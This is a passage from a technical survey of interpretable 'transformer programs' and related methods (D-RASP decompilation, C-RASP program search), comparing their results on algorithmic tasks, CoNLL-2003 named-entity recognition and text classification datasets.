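| `((((` | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4 | `)` |

The second line applies these rules, but it is a learned function that no standard operation could replace. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs and outputs. Across all their programs, standard operations replaced only 34% of attention selections, 30% of output projections and 19% of feed-forward functions. The rest remain as matrices or learned functions that a reader has to interpret. The line count is therefore not comparable with the 892 lines of the pruned 2023 Dyck-1 program, which includes its full lookup tables.

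The task is also easier than the Dyck-1 task for transformer programs. Every input is a valid string, so the program never has to remember an earlier error, and one layer is enough.

Sorting and reversal are easier here too, because the model produces its answer one token at a time and no token repeats. To reverse a sequence, it finds its latest output in the input and outputs the token before it. To sort, it outputs the smallest number larger than its latest output. A transformer program fills in every position at once and must handle repeats, so it has to work out the sequence's length to reverse it, and it cannot sort just by looking for the next larger number. Two of Huang and colleagues' three reversal models get over 99% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the third gets 0%, but this is not evidence that the first two would do well on the version on which transformer programs do so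 poorly.

### What simplification costs

On average, the decompiled programs match the original models on 93% of inputs after the first pruning stage and on 95% after the final stage, though the effect of the final stage varies a lot between programs. Their average accuracy on the tasks is also 95%. These averages exclude all models that could not be decompiled.

| Program | Task accuracy after pruning (%) | After trying standard operations (%) |
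|---|---|---|
| Copying distinct tokens | 93 | 100 |
| Brackets up to 12 deep | 92 | 100 |
| Sorting distinct numbers | 95 | 90 |
| Counting up from one number to another, second model | 94 | 86 |
| Three interleaved majority votes, two-layer model | 89 | 77 |

The last stage can raise accuracy because a clean matching rule may remove errors that pruning introduced. In the last two rows, however, the programs matched their models on at least 90% of inputs after pruning but on fewer than 90% after the last stage, evidently because a standard operation was a poor substitute for what the model had learned.

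### Length generalisation and recoverable programs

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. If the model generalises because it has learned such a program, decompilation should be able to recover it. In line with this, Huang and colleagues could decompile every model in their main algorithmic set that had at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 items, and no others.

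The three algorithmic tasks with no success were copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition. The parity model got 94% on short inputs but 63% on the longest. The addition model fell from 50% to zero.

In the models where recovery failed, replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed the answers too much. Even after the original normalisation was restored, most of these models needed a large share of their internal connections to keep giving the same answers. This suggests they relied on many interacting rules instead of one short method.

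A simpler possible explanation is that a model that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers there, which no short program could match. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. They repeated the decompilation using only inputs of up to 50 items. Three of the models could then be decompiled, but the other three still had almost no match. Erratic behaviour on long inputs therefore explains some but not all of the failures.

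The link between decompilation and generalisation is also weaker when the random seed varies. For each of the eight successful tasks, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in seed. Of these 80 models, 56 could be decompiled and 56 generalised, but the two groups were not identical. Two models trained on interleaved majority votes could be decompiled but did not generalise, while at least three copying models generalised but could not be decompiled.

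Of the 14 models that generalised on formal languages, only nine could be decompiled. One of the other five recognised brackets nested at most three deep, even though the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. A short program for this task exists, since changing the limit in the program above from 4 to 3 would solve it. When decompilation fails, the particular model may have learned something else, or the assumption about layer normalisation may not hold.

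### Searching without a network

Jiang and colleagues search for programs in C-RASP, a language in which each line computes either a true-or-false value or a count over the positions so far. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP if D-RASP's values are rounded, it has no position variable, and its matrices meet certain conditions.

In slightly simplified notation, Jiang and colleagues' program for Dyck-1 is:

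```text
opening  = count("(")
closing  = count(")")
error    = opening < closing
errors   = count(error)
balanced = (errors == 0) and (opening == closing)
```

The program tracks depth and records earlier errors, like the counting method for transformer programs, but its counts have no upper limit, so it works at any length. It appears in the paper as an example and a benchmark program, and the search may not have produced it.

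The search starts from a program and repeatedly makes a random change to one line. A program's score goes up by 1,000 for each example it gets wrong, 200 for each unused rule and 100 for each unit of length, and lower scores are better. The search always accepts a change that doesn't raise the score. If a change raises the score by Δ, the search accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that starts at 1. This technique, simulated annealing, is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a program that no single change improves.

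With the published settings, though, the search would almost never accept a worse program. The smallest possible increase in the score is 100, so the chance of accepting one is at most e^(−100). Unless the code rescales the scores, the search can in effect move only to programs that are at least as good, so it can get stuck.

### Languages, times and limits

For each language, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 strings of up to 100 symbols, with equal numbers inside and outside the language. The search saw 80% of them, and the rest served as a test set. Of the 18 main benchmark languages, 13 reached 100% on both sets, including majority, strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ and several simple patterns. Searches took between 1.3 and 90 seconds. The five imperfect results were:

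| Language | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 99.75 | 99.50 | 3.9 |
| Brackets up to 2 deep | 99.75 | 100.00 | 2.3 |
| Brackets up to 3 deep | 99.00 | 98.01 | 1.5 |
| Brackets up to 12 deep | 99.75 | 98.01 | 1.3 |
| Strings containing at least one *a* | 93.12 | 92.50 | 4.6 |

The last language is one of the simplest, since a program only has to count the *a*s and check that there is at least one. The search found a correct program in a separate experiment, so it may have got stuck here.

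That experiment combined the search with Kind2, a model checker. The researchers translate two C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and Kind2 tries to prove that they accept the same strings. If they don't, Kind2 returns a string that only one of them accepts, which the search then uses as a new example. A proof covers strings of every length, whereas Lee and colleagues' solver checks on transformer programs covered one length at a time. No method can determine for every pair of C-RASP programs whether they accept the same strings, so Kind2 may never finish on some pairs.

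Given a correct program as a specification, the combined system searched for a smaller equivalent. It succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages within the 300-second limit. Dyck-1 took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 of checking. The system ran out of time on the two languages of brackets nested up to 3 and up to 12 deep, and on PT-12, which belongs to a family of languages that require certain letters to appear in a given order. In a harder setting, with only labelled examples and a partial specification, it succeeded on 11 languages.

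A proof of equivalence is only as reliable as the specification. Jiang and colleagues describe majority as strings with at least as many *a*s as *b*s, but their printed program accepts strings with at least as many *b*s as *a*s. If they used that program as the specification, Kind2 would have verified a program for the wrong language.

The search also failed on four languages that C-RASP cannot express: parity and three of the Tomita languages, a standard set. Its training accuracy on these was between 76% and 83%. All four involve remainders, such as whether a count is even or a difference is divisible by three. C-RASP can test whether a position is even, but it has no such test for counts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, transformers failed to generalise to greater lengths on the same four languages. This supports the other direction of the conjectured link, from having no C-RASP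 program to failing to generalise.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that their search is much faster than training a transformer, which took up to 49 minutes in their comparison. However, their transformers were weak. On brackets up to two deep, they got 82.5% at the training lengths, while Huang and colleagues got 100% with one layer and one head. Huang and colleagues chose that model from many training runs, so a fair comparison would have to include the time for all of them.

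### Which scores are comparable

The four approaches apply their constraints at different points, which affects how closely the code reflects a trained network.

| Method | What it constrains | How the program relates to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer programs | The network during training | Exact translation of the hard model |
| Discrete Transformer | The network during training | Formulas fitted to its components |
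| D-RASP decompilation | The trained model, by pruning | At least 90% matching answers after pruning |
| C-RASP search | The set of programs it considers | No network involved |

Tasks with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty. The Discrete Transformer gets 100% on parity, while the other two 2026 methods fail on it. The Discrete Transformer outputs a running parity after each bit and can read its previous answer, so it only has to flip that answer when the next bit is 1. The other two methods have to classify a whole string without any intermediate answers.

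The metrics also differ. Huang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every scored position is right. This makes their figures most comparable to the sequence accuracies of transformer programs, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether their accuracies count single numbers or whole sequences.

The closest comparison is on Dyck-1, where the C-RASP search got 99.5% on its test strings and the best transformer program in the 2026 audit had a sequence accuracy of 98.60%. The tests still differ, because the transformer program had to label all fifteen prefixes correctly, while the C-RASP program classified each string, of up to 100 brackets, only once. The printed C-RASP program could also label every prefix T, P or F, because it computes both `errors` and `balanced` at every position.

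## Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and deciding what kind of thing each refers to. Unlike sorting or bracket checking, it has no exact rule that a short program could follow, and its input is real sentences with a vocabulary of thousands of words. Transformer programs beat standard transformers in both studies that tried it, but the standard transformers were weak, and both kinds of model scored about ten points or more below ordinary taggers from the 2010s.

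### The task and its scores

Both studies used the English data from CoNLL-2003, a shared task in which 16 research teams labelled the same Reuters news stories. The organisers, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give this example, shown here with the labels that the transformer programs use:

| Word | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
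|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

The four types are persons (PER), organisations (ORG), places (LOC) and miscellaneous names (MISC), such as "Italian" or "1000 Lakes Rally". B marks the first word of a name, I marks any further words, and O marks words outside names. "New York City" is labelled B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC. Each word has nine possible labels, which are B and I for each of the four types, plus O.

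A predicted entity counts as correct only if its type and both its boundaries are right. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of real entities that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels "U.N." correctly, calls Ekeus a place and misses Baghdad. One of its two predictions is correct, so precision is 50%. It labeled one of the three entities correctly, so recall is 33% and F1 is 40%. Boundary mistakes lower both precision and recall, since marking only "New York" in "New York City" counts as a wrong prediction and a missed entity.

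### Turning words into categories

In the algorithmic tasks, every symbol has its own value. Doing the same for 10,000 words would make each predicate a grid of 100 million cells. Friedman and colleagues instead describe each word using a few categorical variables with 32 values each. Their best model uses four, which allows 32⁴ (about a million) combinations, enough to give every word a different code.

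Training starts from GloVe vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers per word computed from how often words occur near each other in a very large collection of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so the model starts out with some information about which words belong together. By the end of training, each word has a single value in each of the four variables. This shrinks 300 continuous numbers to four choices, or 20 bits, but it lets a reader list the words that share a value. Here are some of the most common words for six values of one variable:

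| Value | Words |
|---|---|
| 1 | the marker for unknown words, Johnson, Morris, Service |
| 2 | the start and end markers, Bank, York, Commission |
| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England |
| 10 | Netherlands, Finland, countries, Kurdish |

Value 9 looks like a list of countries, and value 2 includes words that often end a name, as in "World Bank" or "New York". Value 1 groups unknown words with surnames, which makes sense because many rare words in the news are names. Other groups are less tidy. Value 3 mixes prepositions with "Saturday" and "match", and the countries are split between two values. A value covers about 310 words on average, so a few examples give only a rough idea of its meaning.

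The rest of the model is simpler than in most of the algorithmic tasks and has no numerical heads. The best version has two layers, each with eight categorical heads and one lookup table. The final classifier can use 23 variables for each word: four for the word itself, one for its position and 18 computed by the heads and tables. Each variable has 32 possible values and there are nine labels, so the classifier can have up to 6,624 weights. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading a program like this as a collection of individually interpretable features rather than as a single algorithm.

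### Results in 2023 and 2025

Friedman and colleagues compared the program with a standard transformer that also started from GloVe vectors and with a lookup that gives each word its most common label in the training data. Lai-Dang and colleagues later reran both models and added their Adaptive Transformer Programs, the variant with altered attention and annealing.

| Study | Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
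|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Transformer program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Standard transformer | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Transformer program | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive Transformer Program | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

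In the 2023 comparison, almost all of the program's advantage is in recall. For every 100 real entities, the standard transformer marks about 78 phrases and gets 63 right, while the program marks about 89 and gets 72 right. The program finds nine more entities and makes one or two more wrong predictions.

The transformer program scored about as well in the rerun, but the standard transformer's F1 fell by almost four points. Its recall barely changed, while its precision dropped from 80.4% to 71.1%. Its new F1 was only 0.4 points above the 2023 score for looking up each word's most common label.

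The adaptive variant scored 0.7 points below the original method, which could easily be chance. When Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder repeatedly resampled the test sentences, the F1 of a system that scored 77 typically varied by up to 1.2 points in either direction. That range doesn't include differences between random seeds. Each of the two 2023 models had the best validation score in a search with three seeds per configuration.

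Lee and colleagues did not include named-entity recognition in their 2026 audit. An exhaustive check would be impossible with 10,000 words, and using a solver would require a formal rule for the right answer, but no such rule exists for names in news stories.

### Why 94% token accuracy says little

Lai-Dang and colleagues also report token accuracies of 94.2% for the transformer program, 94.1% for the adaptive variant and 92.2% for the standard transformer. These are much higher than the F1 scores, but a model that labelled every word O would be about 83% accurate without finding a single entity, because about 83% of the words in the full test set are outside any name.

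The program's accuracy of 94.2% means that 5.8% of its labels are wrong. Only 17% of the words are in names, so there are about a third as many errors as words in names. Accuracy also hides large differences between models. The program leads the standard transformer by 2.0 points in accuracy but by 9.2 points in F1. *Diffusion-MF* (2026), which tests a new way of choosing labels jointly, reports 97.5% accuracy and an F1 of 87.0 on CoNLL-2003 for a model trained from scratch. That model is about three points above the program in accuracy and 11 points above it in F1.

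### Telling places from organisations

"Boston" can mean the city or one of its sports teams, so a model often needs context to label it as a place or an organisation. To see how the program distinguishes the two, Friedman and colleagues compared the classifier's weights for B-LOC and B-ORG. The features with the largest differences included the word's own categories, its position in the sentence and information that attention heads had copied from nearby words. Position may help because many news stories open with a line naming the city they were filed from.

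One first-layer head attends to the previous position, like the heads in the in-context learning and Dyck-2 programs, but it copies one of the previous word's categories instead of the word itself.

In a sentence that begins "In Boston", the start marker is at position 0, "In" is at position 1 and "Boston" is at position 2. The program uses the preposition in three steps:

1. The embedding table gives "In" the value 3 in the variable listed above.
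2. At position 2, the head selects position 1 and copies this value.
3. The classifier raises the score of B-LOC because the copied value is 3, then adds the evidence from Boston's own categories, its position and the other heads.

This rule is sensible but rough. "Saturday" and "match" have the same value as "In", so they also make a place more likely. In "On Saturday Arsenal won", the head would push "Arsenal" towards the wrong label, and other features would have to outweigh it. Lower-case "in" is also missing from the most common words listed for value 3, although it is more common in English than "at", so the program probably gives it a different value and needs a separate weight for it.

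The head attends only to the previous word, which isn't always enough. In "Bank of England", "England" is part of an organisation's name, but the word before it is "of". A second-layer head could copy the first head's output from the previous position to reach two words back. Lai-Dang and colleagues list typical errors that fit this limitation, such as labelling "Apple Inc." a place or getting the boundaries of "New York City" wrong. They suspect that some categorical heads rely too much on nearby words, but they don't report how common each error is.

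The weights show which features the classifier favours, but not how many labels the previous-word head changes. Removing the head and scoring the program again would measure that. Friedman and colleagues take the program's lead over the word lookup as evidence that the program uses context. They are probably right, but part of the lead may come from the word categories, which let the program apply what it learns about one country to another, whereas the lookup treats every word separately.

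### How strong was the standard transformer?

Friedman and colleagues describe the program as on par with the standard transformer, although the program scored 5.6 points higher. But the standard transformer had only about 14,000 training sentences and no pretraining beyond the word vectors. Other published models have scored much higher even with these limits.

The closest comparison is the standard transformer that *Star-Transformer* (2019) uses as a baseline for its modified transformer. This baseline has an F1 of 86.5 without information about the letters in each word. Ma and Hovy (2016), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, trained a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and got 87.0 with GloVe vectors alone. They raised F1 to 91.2 by adding both a small network that processes each word's letters and a conditional random field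 (CRF), a final layer that scores neighbouring labels together. Ganesh and Reddy (2025) got almost the same result in a reproduction study with the same main title.

In *TENER*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) reported an F1 of 89.6 for a standard transformer with character-level information and a CRF. For models pretrained on large amounts of text, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists an F1 of 91.7 for a tagger based on BERT (2018) and 93.6 for the best system in its comparison.

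| Model | Source | F1 | Lead over the transformer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Friedman and colleagues | 70.5 | −5.6 |
| Transformer program | Friedman and colleagues | 76.1 | 0 |
| Standard transformer | *Star-Transformer* | 86.5 | 10.4 |
| Recurrent network, word vectors only | Ma and Hovy | 87.0 | 10.9 |
| Standard transformer with letters and CRF | Yan and colleagues | 89.6 | 13.5 |
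| Recurrent network with letters and CRF | Ma and Hovy | 91.2 | 15.1 |
| BERT tagger | *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* | 91.7 | 15.6 |
| Best pretrained system listed | *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* | 93.6 | 17.5 |

The gap is clearest in recall. The transformer program misses 28% of entities, compared with 14% for the recurrent network that uses only word vectors.

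The program also scores lower than much older systems. Of the 16 systems in the 2003 competition, 15 scored higher than 76.1. Three of these used a maximum entropy model alone, with F1 scores from 83.9 to 88.3. A maximum entropy model adds up weights for a set of features, much as a transformer program's final classifier does, but in these three systems people had designed the features, which included parts of speech, spelling patterns and lists of known names. The comparison suggests that readable features can support much higher scores, although the transformer program had to find its own.

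### Why both 2023 models scored so low

The standard transformer may have scored low partly because it was small. Friedman and colleagues tried widths of up to 256, while the smallest models that Yan and colleagues considered were 512 wide. Keeping the models small made the comparison with the program more even but also made the standard transformer a weaker baseline.

Yan and colleagues also suggest why an ordinary transformer might struggle here. The standard position signals in their baseline reflect how far apart two words are but not which comes first, and order matters for names because a place is more likely after "in" than before it. Ordinary attention also spreads over many words when only a few are useful. They raised F1 from 89.6 to 91.3 after changing the position signals and sharpening the attention. The program's previous-word head is already directional and sharp, because it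 looks only at the word immediately to the left. This may help explain the program's lead, although the standard transformer in the 2023 study may have encoded positions differently.

The small vocabulary probably held back both 2023 models. Friedman and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words and replaced the rest with a single unknown-word marker. Ma and Hovy found that 1,867 of the 5,648 entities in the full test set (33%) contain at least one word that never appears in the training data. If the 10,000 words came from the training sentences, the program received only the marker in place of each of these unseen words. The marker doesn't show whether a word began with a capital letter, which is one of the best clues to a name in English.

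Ma and Hovy's tagger kept the GloVe vectors for words missing from the training data and also took their letters as input. Its F1 on entities with such words was 90.7 when the words were in GloVe, close to the 92.1 it got on familiar words. The transformer program's recall was 71.8%, higher than the 67% of entities made up entirely of words from the training data. If its test sentences had a similar mix, it must also have recognised some names with unfamiliar words, presumably from context.

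Friedman and colleagues removed sentences with more than 30 words, so their test set differs slightly from the standard one. With a start and an end marker, this limit fits the 32 values of the position variable. Removing long sentences could raise or lower F1, because scores depend heavily on the type of text and the filter could change the mix. On stories consisting mainly of data, the three leading taggers tested in *CoNLL#* (2024) scored about 95 for sports but only 74 to 85 for economic news. Measuring the gap precisely would require training one of the stronger taggers on the same filtered sentences, with the same 10,000 words.

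## Text classification

Text classification gives one label to a whole sentence or passage, whereas named-entity recognition labels every word. On four standard datasets, transformer programs score about as well as standard transformers. But on two of them, counting words works equally well, so the similar scores are weak evidence that either model has learned to use context.

### Four datasets and one design

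| Dataset | Input | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | A question | Abbreviation, description, entity, human, location, number |
| MR | A sentence from a film review | Positive, negative |
| Subj | A sentence | Subjective, objective |
| AG News | Sentences from a news article | World, sports, business, science and technology |

The TREC labels describe the kind of answer a question calls for. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the example "Who wrote Hamlet?", which is labeled "human" because the answer is a person.

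Friedman and colleagues describe each word with a few categorical variables, as they did for named-entity recognition, and the program's attention heads and lookup tables compute more variables. The model then averages these features over all the words, and a linear classifier uses the averages to pick the label. Each feature is 0 or 1 for a given word, so its average is the share of words that have it. If two words out of eight have a feature, the classifier receives 0.25 for that feature.

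A linear classifier only multiplies and adds, so it makes no difference whether the model averages the features first or scores each word and then averages the scores. Apart from a constant, the score of label c for a text of n words is

score(c) = (1/n) × Σ (score of word i for label c).

Without tables or attention heads, such a program would just count words, with similar words grouped together. The program can use neighbouring words only through its attention heads.

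The texts have at most 64 words, and the vocabulary is again the 10,000 most common words. Both the transformer program and the standard transformer start from GloVe word vectors. For each model, Friedman and colleagues trained it with three random seeds and kept the run that did best on a held-out tenth of the training data. Training sets range from 5,452 questions for TREC to 120,000 texts for AG News.

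### Where counting words is enough

The 2023 comparison included a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is under each label and ignores word order. All scores are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Bag of words (naive Bayes) | Standard transformer | Transformer program | Program's lead over bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 10.8 |
| MR | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 0.1 |
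| Subj | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 0.4 |
| AG News | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 1.2 |

On MR and Subj, all three methods score within 0.7 points of one another. The program may do something more elaborate than counting words, but these scores give no evidence that it helps. The standard transformer gains nothing from context either, so matching it is not a demanding test.

MR leaves room for improvement. *TATRA* (2026), which prompts a language model with examples generated for each input, reports 91.78%. Film reviews contain many phrases such as "not good", which are misleading if each word is counted separately. A head that copies a category from the previous word could help with these phrases, but both small models achieve almost none of the possible gain.

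TREC is more informative, because the program classifies 54 more of the 500 test questions correctly than naive Bayes does. However, attention may not account for the whole gain. The program starts from word vectors, which naive Bayes lacks, and these should help most when the training set is small. Naive Bayes is also a fairly weak way to use word counts. When Zhang and Lee compared five methods for classifying questions in 2003, a support vector machine using only surface features of the text beat the other four, including naive Bayes. Training the same transformer program without its attention heads would show how much they contribute, but the 2023 paper doesn't include this test.

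### A gap of fifteen questions

The program trails the standard transformer by three percentage points on TREC. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the standard model may make better use of the word vectors or be easier to keep from overfitting. The gap may also be due to chance, because the test set is small. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, give its size as 500 questions. The published scores are consistent with this, since 88.6% of 500 is exactly 443 and 85.6% is exactly 428.

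A score of 85.6% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.856 × 0.144 / 500), or about 1.6 points, and a score of 88.6% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.1 points, and two equally good models would differ by three points or more about one time in six.

Both models answered the same questions, however, so their errors probably overlap, which makes the comparison more precise. The standard transformer got 57 questions wrong and the program 72. If both models missed at least 36 of the same questions, the gap would be at least about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper doesn't give the overlap. Neither calculation includes the variation between random seeds.

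The program's lead over naive Bayes is much more secure, at more than four standard errors even if errors are independent.

### The 2025 rerun

Lai-Dang and colleagues reran both models and added their Adaptive Transformer Programs to the comparison. This time the original transformer program beat the standard transformer on all four datasets, including TREC.

| Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
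|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Transformer program | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Adaptive Transformer Program | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

The order on TREC changed mainly because the standard transformer scored lower than in 2023. It lost 5.2 points (26 questions), while the program lost 1.4 points (seven questions). The program now leads by only four questions. As with named-entity recognition, the standard transformer in the rerun is a weak baseline. On MR, Subj and AG News, it scores lower than naive Bayes did in 2023.

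The rerun has no word-counting baseline, so the comparison here uses the 2023 figures for naive Bayes. The original program is slightly less accurate than naive Bayes on MR and Subj, and the adaptive version is 2.2 points less accurate on Subj. Lai-Dang and colleagues list subtle subjective language as a typical cause of failure on Subj but don't count how often it occurs. The adaptive version is more accurate than the original program only on MR.

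### Shorter programs

The adaptive programs are also shorter, by the researchers' own count of active components.

| Dataset | Original program (lines) | Adaptive program (lines) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 5,520 | 827 | 85% |
| MR | 3,972 | 773 | 81% |
| Subj | 3,065 | 1,954 | 36% |
| AG News | 1,881 | 1,790 | 5% |

On TREC, the shorter program gets three fewer questions right, a negligible difference. The 5,520 lines are hard to explain. Under the stated counting rule, a head with 64 possible query values adds at most about 130 lines: 64 conditions, 64 return statements and a few calls. The largest models in the 2023 search had three layers of eight heads, which would come to at most about 3,200 lines. The 2025 models may have been larger, or the count may include code that the rule doesn't mention. A lookup table with two 64-value inputs has 4,096 combinations, so including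 even one could account for the difference.

The reduction in program length ranges from 5% to 85% across datasets, with one program of each kind compared per dataset. Because length also varies between training runs, much of the reduction on TREC could come from an unusually long baseline program.

### How "how many people" leads to a number

Friedman and colleagues trace one TREC question that begins "how many people" and contains the word "world". The correct label is "number". By itself, "world" suggests a location, but a second-layer attention head supplies evidence for a number.

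This head uses the current word's category as its query and positions as its keys, so the category determines which position the head reads. The head then copies another category from the word at that position. If the start marker is at position 0, as in the other tasks, position 1 holds the first word of the question.

| Category of current word | Position read | Words with such a category |
|---|---|---|
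| 0, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 1 | how, are, year |
| 1, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 | 4 | for, when, there, date |
| 2, 3 | 5 | none among the printed words |
| 15 | 2 | people, time |

The program reaches its answer in four steps:

1. The embedding table gives "how" the value 7 in its first variable. "When", "year", "time", "date" and "people" have the same value.
2. At "world", the head copies a 7 from one of the early positions, probably from "how".
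3. The classifier raises the score of "number" at "world" because of the copied 7.
4. The model averages the scores of all the words. "How", "many" and "people" favour "number" most strongly, and most of the other words favour it too.

The head therefore lets one informative word influence the scores of several others, whereas "how" would count for only a tenth of a plain average over ten words. Unlike naive Bayes, the head can also distinguish a question that starts with "how" from one that contains it later, because it attends to fixed positions.

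The rule is rough, because "How did the war start?" also begins with "how" but asks for a description. The copied 7 would push it towards "number", and other features would have to outweigh that for the classification to be correct. Value 7 also includes "are", "for" and "there", which reveal little about the question type.

The printed code covers only 16 categories, although the paper gives 64 for these datasets, so the example may come from a smaller model than the one that scored 85.6%. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the example programs Friedman and colleagues published cover the algorithmic tasks and named-entity recognition but not text classification. The 2026 audit by Lee and colleagues also left out text classification.

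### Hand-written rules and pretrained models

Mehta and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, write a transformer's weights without any training. The agent could print examples of the task, and it revised its model based on accuracy on 200 visible questions. Its TREC models averaged 87.3% accuracy on the test set over two runs, 1.7 points above the 2023 transformer program. That difference could easily be due to chance.

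The agent's best model searches for about 400 keyword patterns and applies the matching rule with the highest priority. It labels questions that start with "who" as "human" and those that start with "where" as "location". Questions with "how did" or "how does" are labelled "description", and other questions with "how" are labelled "number". These rules take priority over those for nouns such as "people", so the model correctly labels "how many people" as "number". If nothing matches, it defaults to "entity". A score in the mid-80s on TREC therefore requires little more than question words, keywords and a sensible order of priority. The transformer program may have learned something similar, although it adds up evidence instead of following a single rule.

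The scores below from language models pretrained on large amounts of text show roughly how high scores can go. These models answered from prompts, without training on these datasets' labels.

| Method | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer program (2023) | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Hand-written transformer | 87.3 | – | – | – |
| Language model with *TATRA* prompts | 86.15 | 91.78 | 82.18 | 85.61 |
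| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 86.27 | – | – | 83.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 84.73 | – | – | 86.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 91.3 |

The GPT-4o-mini scores are from *TextReasoningBench* (2026). The Gemini score is from *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), where Gemini was the best of eleven language models on AG News. None of these models is among today's strongest.

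The transformer program is level with the prompted models on TREC and AG News and well ahead on Subj. It trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn each dataset's conventions, such as where business news ends and technology news begins, while the prompted models had to infer them from the label names or a few examples. Its results on these datasets therefore don't show that it understands the sentences better. On MR, where the labels need less explanation, the program is almost 14 points behind.

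### Programs that generate text

In all of these tasks, the program predicts a label. Lai-Dang and colleagues state that their framework lacks the decoding mechanism it would need to produce translations or summaries of varying length word by word. No one appears to have published a transformer program trained to model or generate ordinary language.

The architecture doesn't rule out generating text. Heads can already be limited to earlier positions, as in the bracket tasks, and a program that predicted the next word could run repeatedly on its own output. But such a program would be harder to read. With 10,000 possible next words instead of nine labels, the final classifier of the named-entity program would grow from a few thousand weights to as many as 7.4 million.

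The closest results come from replacing parts of existing language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model summaries of where an attention head attends and asked it to write Python programs that predict the head's attention from the text. They then ranked the programs by how well each predicted the head's behaviour on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70% between predicted and actual attention on a collection of simple stories.

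When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a 16% rise means going from 20 to about 23. Accuracy on question-answering tests was largely preserved. But three-quarters of the heads and all the feed-forward layers remained ordinary neural networks, so most of the computation was still unreadable.

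*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that passes every prediction through a layer of explicit concepts. A reader can see which concepts contributed to a word, but an ordinary transformer still computes those concepts. Huang and colleagues decompiled models into programs that produce the answers themselves, one token at a time, but they worked only with small models trained on synthetic tasks and left language models as an open question.
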